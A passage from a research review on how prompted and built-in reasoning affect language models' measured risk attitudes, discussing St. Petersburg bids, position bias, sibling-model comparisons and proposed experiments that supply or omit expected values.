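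A price list measures a model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values the same as a gamble. Position bias most affects answers near this point, because the two options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster had seven open models choose between pairs of portfolios without written reasoning, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had nearly equal estimated value.

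The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model has the shallow choice curve from the first section, where each additional sure token raises the log-odds of taking the sure amount by 0.5. If the sure amount always comes first, and coming first adds 1 to the log-odds of taking it, the crossing moves down by 1 / 0.5 = 2 tokens. A model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.5 would then have a measured value of 7.5 and look clearly risk averse. If asking for reasoning increased the position advantage from 0 to 1, an experimenter who used only this order would conclude that reasoning had made the model more cautious.

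Asking every question in both orders largely solves this problem, because the bias pushes the crossing down in one order and up in the other. Mikaelson and colleagues vary the order, and Buchanan and Foster average over it before they estimate β. The larger position bias alone therefore doesn't explain the changes in β in the table.

### Calculating first in the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game is a classic puzzle about risk in which the expected value is infinite. The player flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so each possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected value:

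½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play, but most people offer a small amount.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. The plain prompt requested only a number. A second prompt told the model to calculate the expected value first and then name its maximum price. It requested the "result only" of the calculation, so the model had to state an expected value but did not have to show its working or discuss the decision. This is a narrower intervention than a general request to reason. Huang and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7, and took the median bid for each model.

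With the plain prompt, 25 models gave finite bids at temperature 0 and 26 at 0.7. When they had to calculate first, 23 gave finite bids at both temperatures and the other five gave infinite answers. The median bid across models showed no consistent change, falling from $20 to $10 at temperature 0 but rising from $10 to $20 at 0.7. Most models could therefore write down an infinite expected value and still offer only a modest price.

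This looks like strong evidence of risk aversion that survives the calculation, but the game makes even slight risk aversion look dramatic. With the power utility function from the first section and r between 0 and 1, the game's certainty equivalent is:

C = (1 / (2^r − 1))^(1 / (1−r))

A certainty equivalent of $10 corresponds to an r of about 0.22, which is only slightly risk averse on Holt and Laury's scale, and $20 corresponds to about 0.09, which is close to neutral. A finite bid may also have little to do with risk. Huang and colleagues note that models could have learned what counts as a reasonable number in such questions, which is plausible because the puzzle is famous.

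Their variations on the game are more informative. In one, the game ends after 20 tosses, and a player who has not yet thrown heads receives 2^20 dollars. The expected value is then $21, with $1 from each of the 20 tosses and $1 from the payment for throwing no heads. In another, the player has $10,000 and can play 100 times at a fixed price, so they can afford at most $100 per game. In a third, the model is told that it has either $100 or $10,000, and in a fourth, that it has a low-, middle- or high-income occupation.

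Huang and colleagues counted how many of the 28 models simply followed the calculation. Infinite bids count too, because the expected value is infinite. Each cell shows the count at temperature 0, then at 0.7.

| Variation | Bid that follows the calculation | Plain prompt | Calculate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | exactly $21 | 25, 26 | 25, 25 |
| 100 games with $10,000 | $100 per game | 15, 13 | 22, 22 |
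| $100 or $10,000 available | all or nearly all the money | 13, 13 | 18, 19 |
| Stated occupation | an infinite or similarly extreme bid | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the 20-toss game, almost all the models bid in line with the expected value even when the prompt asked only for a number. Calculation was evidently no obstacle for them, and asking for it explicitly changed almost nothing. (Some of the direct answers may have included reasoning. Huang and colleagues disabled built-in reasoning for most models but ran OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4 at a medium setting, and they extracted bids by hand when a model ignored the required format.)

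The calculation had more influence when the expected value was infinite and the prompt set a spending limit. The number of models that bid up to the limit in the repeated game rose from 15 to 22 at temperature 0. An infinite expected value is higher than any affordable price, so a model that bids by expected value alone should offer everything it has. This makes the model look much less risk averse, but the bid is hardly wiser, because someone who pays $10,000 to play once has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of winning at least that much.

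Asking for a calculation can also change the effect of other instructions. When Huang and colleagues added "Imagine you are a human" to the plain prompt at temperature 0, bids fell in 32 of 140 comparisons. When they added it to the prompt that asked for the expected value first, bids fell in 59 of 140. This may be because more of the bids under that prompt had followed the calculation to an extreme and so had further to fall. The calculated value did not fix the bid, since the added phrase could still change it.

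Huang and colleagues excluded several other open models they tried, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, because these models could not compute the game's expected value correctly. This is sensible for a study of how models use a calculation, but it limits what the experiment can show about miscalculation. The excluded models are the most likely to make arithmetic errors when answering directly, and written reasoning might have made the most difference for them.

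### Why the results differ

Model size can be at most part of the explanation. The four models in Buchanan and Foster's reasoning test are small, and long explanations may give small models more chances to make mistakes. But the four are about the same size, and reasoning reduced risk aversion in two of them and increased it in the other two.

The subject of the question probably matters as well. Tokens in an abstract game have no use outside it, so a model that has to justify its choice has little to discuss except the numbers. For an annual investment portfolio, the model can draw on familiar financial advice, some of which recommends caution. Asking for reasoning could therefore move a model towards expected value in the token game and away from it in the portfolio task. This is a guess, because none of these three studies tested the same models on both tasks with and without reasoning.

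The measures differ too. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 means risk neutrality on one particular gamble. Buchanan and Foster's β summarises choices across hundreds of portfolio pairs and depends on the assumed formula for value. A bid in the St. Petersburg game reflects both an attitude to risk and views on what price is reasonable. The same change in behaviour could therefore be large on one measure and barely visible on another.

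In all three experiments, though, the arithmetic was easy, already done, or something the chosen models could do, so the results provide little evidence about how often reasoning corrects a miscalculation. They do suggest that reasoning can change choices in other ways, most clearly in Buchanan and Foster's test, where the prompt already included the expected returns.

A better test of the arithmetic explanation would vary the difficulty of the arithmetic. An experimenter could give a model gambles with the same expected value and a similar spread, some with round numbers and others with awkward ones such as a 37% chance of $84. If written reasoning works by correcting errors, its effect should be largest for the awkward gambles. If it works by making the model adopt expected value as its rule, the effect should be about as large for easy gambles, such as a coin flip between 20 tokens and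 nothing.

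## Does built-in reasoning have the same effect as a request to reason?

When a prompt asks a model to reason, the model writes an explanation much as it would for any user. Developers train models with built-in reasoning on long worked solutions, many of them to mathematical problems, and these models then write something similar before they answer. They may calculate expected values even when the prompt gives no hint that they should.

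Asking models to reason had mixed effects on their risk attitudes. In both of the main experiments on built-in reasoning, models that had it made choices close to expected-value maximisation. However, researchers use the phrase "reasoning models" for several different comparisons, and in most of them the models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

### What each comparison holds fixed

Some models have a switch for their built-in reasoning, so a researcher can test the same model with and without it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does this with five frontier models and 100 moral scenarios. A change in the answers can't come from the model's size or training, because the weights are the same, but it may still come from a difference in the prompts. For example, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tells models to reply with a single letter when reasoning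 is off and to think step by step when it is on, so his comparison can't separate the effect of built-in reasoning from the effect of a request to reason.

Developers also release sibling models, which share a base model but are then trained differently. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons first. If the two versions choose differently, the cause could be what Think learned in training or the text it writes before choosing.

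Other studies compare models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o was more risk averse than the company's reasoning model o1-mini when both simulated the answers of survey respondents, but those other differences could also explain the gap.

| Comparison | Example | What stays the same | What may differ besides the reasoning |
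|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reasoning on or off | Qwen3 8B in both modes | Weights | Prompt, limit on length |
| Sibling models | Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct | Size, base model | Later training |
| Unrelated models | o1-mini and GPT-4o | The question | Size, data, all training |

Switching a model's reasoning off does not undo its training. A model that has practised thousands of calculations may have learned to do some of them without writing anything down. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off could then show a smaller effect than comparing sibling models.

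### Reasoning models against conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary chooser that always maximises the expected payoff. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open, and six were snapshots from the training of Olmo 3. Every question was based on one of three pairs of options. The last column of the table gives the values of r, the risk-aversion parameter from the first section, at which someone with a power utility function would stop choosing the option with the higher expected value.

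| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Choice reverses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | r is above 0.27 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | r is above 0.37 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | r is below −0.24 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. Ge and colleagues presented the options in both orders and asked for a choice alone, a choice with one sentence of explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. This produced 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 questions with stated probabilities. Another 288 questions listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating probabilities. Each model answered every question ten times.

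Among the commercial models, those that Ge and colleagues classify as reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) made choices that correlated with the expected-value maximiser's at 0.86 to 1. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the maximiser's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked options where people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. The closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with human choices.

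A model that picked the option with the higher expected value 60% of the time on every question would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a model nearly always picks that option. But the reasoning models were also decisive, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Both the order and the switch from gains to losses strongly affected the conversational models.

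Every model moved away from the maximiser when it was given the payoff histories. The shift was modest for most of the commercial reasoning models but large for the conversational models and nearly all the open reasoning models. A model given a payoff history has to estimate the probabilities before it can calculate anything, so its reasoning can go wrong at more steps.

These are mostly comparisons between unrelated models. GPT-5.1 is a later model than GPT-4.1, for instance, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's full-size models became more risk neutral across generations even with built-in reasoning off. Ge and colleagues also don't state how much reasoning they allowed each model, apart from a limit on output length, so the labels "reasoning" and "conversational" describe kinds of model rather than measured amounts of reasoning.

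The experiment has only three base pairs, so it is also a coarse test of risk attitude. Anyone with an r between −0.24 and 0.27 makes the same choices as the maximiser in all three. The loss versions give the same range if the utility function treats losses as a mirror image of gains. A model could therefore match the maximiser in every pair and still fall within Holt and Laury's "slightly risk averse" category, which starts at 0.15.

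The fitted parameters show the same problem. Ge and colleagues estimate the utility function's exponent, 1 − r, where a value of 1 means risk neutrality. Their estimate for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, which indicates mild risk aversion, but its reported 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which indicates risk seeking. Exponents on either side of 1 can fit the choices almost perfectly, because the formula also has a probability-distortion parameter that can offset the exponent. Ge and colleagues advise caution with these estimates.

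### Explanations after the choice

Asking for an explanation changed the conversational models' choices more than the reasoning models'. For most models, a one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to an expected-value maximiser's than no explanation did, but a mathematical explanation often left them further away than the one-sentence explanation did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as both kinds of explanation moved its choices away from expected value. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed.

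It seems odd that asking for mathematics should make choices fit the mathematics less well. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may write more when asked for a mathematical explanation, without reasoning any better. Another possible explanation is the order of the answer. The prompt asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that follows it literally gives its choice first. Later calculations can't affect that choice, although the request for an explanation still could. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards, so their result is weak evidence about prompted reasoning, in which the model writes its reasoning before choosing.

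The length limit may also have affected the results. Ge and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and calculated each choice rate from the answers that contained a valid choice. If a model ran out of tokens while reasoning, that answer was excluded, so the remaining answers would over-represent the occasions when it reached a conclusion quickly. Two of the open reasoning models, Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think, changed noticeably when asked for a mathematical explanation. Truncation is one possible reason, but the published results are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

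### Is it the training in mathematics?

The open models allow a closer comparison because Ge and colleagues included related conversational and reasoning versions. The table gives their estimates for questions with stated probabilities, with the conversational version first. The fitting procedure restricts decisiveness, the steepness of the choice curve, to between 0.01 and 1,000.

| Sibling pair | Exponent (1 = risk neutral) | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
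|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: Instruct → Math | 0.84 → 0.85 | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3 30B: Instruct → Thinking | 0.94 → 0.87 | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B: Instruct → Think | 0.88 → 1.33 | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

In the two Qwen pairs, the siblings have nearly the same exponent but differ greatly in decisiveness, especially for losses, where the Instruct versions choose almost at random. The Olmo exponent does change, but the three base pairs can't distinguish 1.33 from mild risk aversion either. The siblings therefore differ mainly in choice noise, and the conversational models' departures from expected value are not evidence of a dislike of risk here.

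Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. In their sample, every open model trained this way behaves like a reasoning model when the probabilities are stated. The advantage is less reliable when models are given payoff histories instead. Qwen2.5 Math's decisiveness falls to 7 for gains and below 1 for losses, while Qwen3 30B Thinking stays above 500 for both.

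The snapshots of Olmo 3 7B complicate this conclusion. In this later training, developers usually train the model to imitate example answers, then train it on preferred answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward correct ones. After the imitation stage, Think was already close to maximum decisiveness for gains, and the later stages made no systematic difference to choices with stated probabilities. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that the siblings diverge during imitation. But Instruct started its own imitation stage from Think's snapshot, so it had already learned from the examples used to train Think, and it still chose like a conversational model.

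Training on worked reasoning is evidently not enough to affect the model's choices. Either Instruct's further training weakened what it had learned, or the model needs to write out its reasoning each time for it to affect the choice. Comparing sibling models can't show which explanation is right, but testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off can.

### Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3

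In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also compared Olmo 3 7B Think with Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They mainly studied how induced emotions affect decisions, but they also tested every model in a neutral condition.

They began with four axioms of rational choice, the conditions under which someone's choices can be described by a utility function:

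- Completeness requires a definite comparison between any two options. The model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, for example, and then faced the same options in reverse order. A changed answer counted as a violation.
- Transitivity rules out cycles. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.
- Continuity requires a single switching point. The model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points.
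- Independence means that adding the same extra possibility to both options should not reverse a preference. If a model prefers $30 to $20, it should still prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both options otherwise pay $10.

Models complied with the axioms more often with thinking on, which is evidence of consistency but little evidence about attitudes to risk. The prompt for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so cautious answers could be wrong simply because they broke that instruction. The completeness test also penalises position bias, so a reduction in position bias alone would raise the score.

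The risky-choice task had no such goal. The model chose between a sure sum of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a larger prize. Tak and colleagues set the prizes so that the gamble's expected value ranged from about 15% below the sure sum to 15% above it. For example, when the choice is between a sure $20 and a 40% chance of a prize, a risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble if the prize is $55 (an expected value of $22) and refuses it if the prize is $45 (an expected value of $18).

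With thinking on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. Its utility exponent was about 1, and it treated probabilities almost exactly as stated. In a separate task with equal chances of winning and losing amounts between $5 and $14, it gave losses about the same weight as gains. Without thinking, the models' choice curves were often nearly flat, so the difference in expected value had little influence on their choices.

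A flat curve near 50% means the model is ignoring the amounts, but one near zero gambles may mean the model is consistently cautious. The example model from the first section, with an r of 0.29, would refuse every gamble in this task, because even at a 70% chance of winning it needs an expected value about 16% above the sure sum. The win-or-lose task helps to separate these cases. In several models without thinking, the fitted equation implied that a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept the gamble, which a dislike of risk can't explain. Tak and colleagues interpreted such results as failures to represent the task and limited their main analysis of preferences to thinking models.

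In many cases the model had no stable risk attitude to measure until it reasoned, so the on/off comparison doesn't show a risk-averse model becoming risk neutral. Miscalculation may be part of the reason, since these gambles require harder arithmetic than halving 20 tokens, but the task doesn't distinguish miscalculation from position bias or a failure to follow the question.

Even with thinking on, the models didn't base every decision on expected value. They strongly preferred an urn with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds, a choice that no single calculation can decide. When a prompt told Qwen3 4B to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled. Tak and colleagues print a sample of Qwen3 8B's reasoning, which refers to the requested fear and then considers how a frightened person would choose. Built-in reasoning can evidently follow a standard other than expected value when the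 prompt supplies one.

### Comparing the two kinds of reasoning directly

Qwen3 8B's choices followed value more closely when Buchanan and Foster asked it to explain them, and also when Tak and colleagues switched on its built-in reasoning. But only Tak and colleagues' experiment required the model to work out expected values itself.

A proper test would give one model the same gambles under four conditions: thinking off with a direct answer, thinking off with a request to reason, thinking on without a request, and thinking on with a request. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the first three on general question-answering tasks. None of the risk studies above includes all four.

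The two kinds of reasoning may differ in their effect on position bias. Requests to reason increased the influence of position relative to content in Buchanan and Foster's four small models, whereas order had almost no effect on the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Order can still affect a model's choice when the options are equally good. Foster had six models play a game in which two players each choose between two actions and their prizes depend on whether the choices match. In one version, both actions are equally good if the opponent is equally likely to choose either. In that version, with reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies in one of the two roles. Three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies each.

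This was a strategic game, not a set of gambles, but the token price list also has a tie, at 10 tokens. A risk-neutral model that breaks the tie by taking whichever option comes first would get a reading of 9.5 in one order and 10.5 in the other.

### When reasoning can't be switched off

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off requires direct answers, which are not always available. Mikaelson and colleagues had direct answers from fifteen OpenAI models, but Huang and colleagues left reasoning on in o3 and Grok-4. Lei and colleagues fully disabled thinking in five of the six models they tested. Foster ran his three open models both ways but tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash only with reasoning on. The providers of those last three models return summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a researcher can't fully check what a model calculated.

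Turning off a model's built-in reasoning, where that is possible, may not stop it from reasoning in its response. Lei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking disabled, still wrote explicit reasoning steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across models, such steps were least common for yes/no questions, more common for multiple choice, and most common for open-ended questions. In the five models with thinking fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses to open-ended questions from near zero to about 40%. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, so the visible steps had probably been helping.

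The format of a risk question therefore affects how direct the answer is. A choice between "A" and "B" is more likely to produce a bare answer than a question about the most a model would pay for a gamble. An experimenter who turns thinking off and uses both formats may compare an unreasoned choice with a reasoned price. Checking the responses for extra text, and separately analysing those that contain it, would reduce this problem.

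If a model always reasons, researchers usually use its lowest effort setting in place of a direct answer. But even a little reasoning may be enough for a simple gamble, which needs only a multiplication or two. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested other decision tasks. On one, low-effort thinking did clearly better than a fast mode. On another, with 1,200 instances, raising effort from low to medium or from medium to high produced no detectable gain. If the same holds for gambles, comparing low and high effort could show no change in risk attitude even when reasoning has a large effect compared with no reasoning.

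Effort settings also don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, across four benchmarks and eight models, higher effort often increased overall success but could fail on tasks that lower effort solved. Users can't observe how much reasoning they receive. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested at different effort settings whether models put protecting someone ahead of the physical consequences of an action. More effort reduced this tendency in several models, but not steadily or in all of them. The study treats settings as comparable only within a model. "Low" for one provider's model may involve more reasoning than "medium" for another's.

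A strict limit on output length is an even weaker substitute, because it favours answers that the model reached quickly. Researchers who use a limit should report how many answers it removed for each gamble, because gambles with harder arithmetic are likely to need longer answers and so lose more of them.

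## What remains of a risk attitude when the model need not calculate?

Asking a model to reason can affect more than its arithmetic, so a researcher may prefer to leave the reasoning instructions unchanged and make the arithmetic unnecessary. If the model still accepts less than a gamble's expected value, an arithmetic error is a much less likely explanation.

### Three ways to remove the arithmetic

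The most direct way is to supply the expected value. For the token game, the prompt could be:

> Option A: 8 tokens for certain. Option B: a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. Option B has an expected value of 10 tokens. Which option do you choose?

The model now only has to compare 8 with 10. It can still choose the 8, because the prompt doesn't state a goal.

Researchers can also offer options that have the same expected value:

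> Option A: 10 tokens for certain. Option B: a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. Which option do you choose?

A correct calculation can't favour either option here. If the model regularly takes the sure 10, either it has miscalculated and found one option better, or something other than the calculation explains the choice.

The remaining way is a separate skill test, in which the prompt sets the goal:

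> Your only goal is to maximise the expected number of tokens. Option A: 8 tokens for certain. Option B: a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. Which option do you choose?

When the prompt gives a goal, Option B is the right answer whatever the model's attitude to risk. The model still has to do the arithmetic, so the researcher finds out whether it can. If it chooses B here but takes the 8 when the prompt gives no goal, the reason is not that it can't calculate.

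### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

In their experiment on financial stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models each gamble's expected value. Each gamble had equal chances of paying half its expected value or one and a half times as much. The smallest had an expected value of $10 and paid $5 or $15, while the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The researchers paired each gamble with 41 sure amounts, evenly spaced from its lower payoff to its higher one, and the models answered each question 50 times. The prompt asked for an explanation before the answer, and the researchers left built-in reasoning at each provider's default setting.

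The table gives the approximate risk premium as a share of the gamble's expected value. The last column converts the premium at the highest stakes into a certainty equivalent.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
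| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |

No sensible premium for this gamble could exceed 50% of the expected value, because even the worse outcome pays half the expected value. Claude Sonnet 5's premium at the highest stakes was therefore almost half the possible maximum. The sure amounts on the list were 2.5% of the expected value apart, so a premium of 5% is two steps and 15% is six. The premium at $10 is close to the smallest the list can detect, but the premium at $10 million is well above that.

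Miscalculation is a poor explanation for these premiums, because a model would have to ignore the expected value in the prompt and use a worse figure of its own. The premiums also grow with the stakes, which doesn't look like an arithmetic error either, since the sums are the same apart from the zeros. A chooser who forgot the lower payoff, for example, would value the smallest gamble at $7.50 and the largest at $7.5 million, a premium of 25% in both cases.

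The differences between models are also evidence against miscalculation as the cause of the premiums. The two models that stayed close to risk neutral, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, are older or much smaller than the other four. If weak arithmetic were the cause, we would expect the less capable models to have the largest premiums.

No single utility curve of the usual form fits the four cautious models. With the power utility function from the first section, a premium of 5% on this gamble corresponds to an r of about 0.4, and a premium of 15% to about 1.1. A constant r would give the same percentage at every stake. Economists often explain growing premiums by adding the payoffs to the chooser's existing wealth, since a few dollars hardly matter to someone with $100,000. This could fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which was neutral at $10, but it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 gave up a tenth of the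 expected value with only a few dollars at stake.

Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the frontier models respond to the stakes. The models may be reproducing a pattern in their training data, since people also become more cautious as the stakes rise. Or later training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences.

### The same models without a supplied value

The stakes experiment has no matched version that omits the expected value, so we don't know whether having that figure affected the models' choices. If such a version produced the same premiums, calculation was probably never the difficulty. If it produced larger ones, the figure might have corrected an error or suggested how to choose.

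The nearest comparison comes from another experiment in the same study, which Mikaelson and colleagues call the anchor study. It used bare coin-flip gambles with expected values between $4 and $200, with no story and no named beneficiary. They report where each model's certainty equivalent lies between the gamble's lower and higher payoffs, on a scale u from 0 to 1. For coin-flip gambles, this converts to a premium as follows:

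risk premium / expected value = 2s × (0.5 − u)

Here s is the standard deviation of the payoffs divided by the expected value. In the stakes experiment s was 0.5, so the premium is 0.5 − u. The anchor study included gambles with less spread (s = 0.15) and with more (s = 1). The table converts that study's readings at those extremes to s = 0.5, on the assumption that a gamble of medium spread would fall between them.

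| Model | Anchor study, $4 to $200 | Supplied expected value, $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4–9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2–7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2–3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2–3% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8–19% | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3 8B | no valid reading | within 4% of zero |

In the anchor study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first sure amount below the expected value, so 2–3% is effectively risk-neutral. The four frontier models were no more cautious in that study than in the stakes experiment, apart from small differences that the spacing of the lists could explain. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were, if anything, slightly more cautious when given the expected value, which suggests that they didn't need it.

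Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was clearly risk averse in the anchor study but almost neutral in the stakes experiment. Asking for reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model also wrote out its reasoning in the anchor study. Mikaelson and colleagues read those explanations and found that the model treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified, then picked a default that changed with the stakes. A prompt that states the expected value may make expected value the obvious default.

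Qwen3 8B had no stable risk attitude to measure in the anchor study. When the payoffs were furthest apart, it took the sure amount all the way to the bottom of the list. When they were closest together, its choices were too erratic to yield a certainty equivalent. Its near-neutral result in the stakes experiment could mean that it compared the two dollar figures in the prompt and chose the larger. If so, the result is little evidence of how it would choose without the calculated figure.

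This is still a comparison between two experiments with different prompts and lists of sure amounts. A proper test would use identical prompts and remove only the sentence containing the expected value. It would also cross that change with the request for reasoning, giving four conditions:

| | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value omitted | The model must calculate without writing | The model can calculate in writing |
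| Expected value supplied | The model only has to compare two numbers | The model only has to compare, but can discuss the choice |

If a model is cautious only when it answers without reasoning and isn't given the expected value, miscalculation is a plausible cause. If reasoning has just as large an effect when the prompt supplies the expected value, as in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, the cause is something other than miscalculation.

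### Does a supplied statistic recommend itself?

Bernheim and colleagues warned that people may take a stated average as a hint about what the experimenter wants. The problem may be more serious for language models, because many textbook questions state an expected value and then ask for the better option. A model could move towards risk neutrality because the prompt resembles these questions, even if it had calculated correctly all along.

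A placebo could test this. The experimenter adds a sentence of the same form, but with a statistic, such as the median, that doesn't spare the model the arithmetic. The gambles need uneven odds so that the median differs from the expected value. In a coin flip, both are halfway between the two payoffs, by the usual convention for the median.

Suppose a gamble pays $84 with 63% probability and $11 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure $55. The gamble's expected value is 0.63 × 84 + 0.37 × 11 = 52.92 + 4.07 = $56.99. Its median is $84, because the higher payoff occurs more than half the time, and its variance is about 1,242. Three choosers might all take the $55 for different reasons when the prompt contains no statistic. The first wants the higher average but forgets the $11 payoff, so it values the gamble at $52.92. The second calculates correctly but dislikes risk (an r of about 0.14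 is enough). The third doesn't calculate, and gambles only if the prompt gives a dollar statistic above $55.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Forgets the $11 | Dislikes risk | Follows the dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | takes $55 | takes $55 | takes $55 |
| "The expected value is $56.99." | gambles | takes $55 | gambles |
| "The median payoff is $84." | takes $55 | takes $55 | gambles |
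| "The variance is 1,242." | takes $55 | takes $55 | takes $55 |

A model that miscalculated and one that follows any dollar figure will both switch to the gamble when told the true expected value. Stating the median separates them, because it doesn't correct the miscalculation. Stating the variance tests whether mentioning any statistic changes how the model thinks about the gamble. A model that becomes more cautious when it reads the variance may be responding to the prompt's emphasis, since the payoffs and probabilities already contained that information.

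The experimenter could also supply a false expected value. If the sure amount is $60 and the gamble's true expected value is $56.99, but the prompt gives it as $65, a risk-neutral model will gamble if it relies on the stated figure and take the $60 if it calculates the value correctly. This shows whether the model uses the supplied number, which matters when supplying the true value doesn't change its choices. However, a model that detects the error may treat the question as a trick rather than an ordinary choice. Its written reasoning, where available, could reveal this.

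Any added sentence might shift an unstable model, so the placebos themselves need a control. Mikaelson and colleagues have a useful design for this, although they didn't use it for statistics. They added one sentence at a time in a fixed position in the token game. Some were irrelevant, such as a remark that it was Tuesday, while others could push the model one way, such as a claim that most people choose the certain amount. At least 80% of the sentences had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, the narrowest range containing 80% of the certainty equivalents was 0.91 tokens wide. If stating the expected value moved that model by half a token, the experimenter would need to show that an arbitrary sentence didn't do the same.

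The wording of the statistic also matters, because "expected value" is a technical term that may call up a textbook rule. An experimenter could instead give the same number as "the average payoff over many plays", or list the two products without adding them. If the effect depended on the technical term, that would suggest it came from recognition of a familiar exercise rather than from help with arithmetic.

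### Gambles with equal expected values

Another way to keep expected value from deciding the choice is to make it equal across the options. Common risk questionnaires often fail to do this. Wang and colleagues gave several language models a standard questionnaire on financial risk. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These options score from 1 to 4 for risk tolerance, and their expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a model that only maximises expected value gets the highest risk-tolerance score. Only the choice between the middle two options, which have the same expected value, separates appetite for risk from the pursuit of a higher expected value.

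For their more quantitative work, Wang and colleagues randomly generated pairs of gambles, some with equal expected values and some with different ones. When expected values are equal, a linear utility function predicts no preference, so a consistent choice of the safer gamble indicates the direction of any curvature. Measuring how much expected value the model will give up requires pairs with different expected values.

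Marks and Vollberg (2026) included both kinds of question in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They mainly studied how models rate the feelings that gains and losses would cause, but they also had nine models choose between sure amounts and coin-flip gambles. The outcomes were gains and losses of £0.20 to £12, and the gamble was listed first half the time. The table shows how often eight of the models gambled when each question was asked in a separate prompt.

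| Model | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
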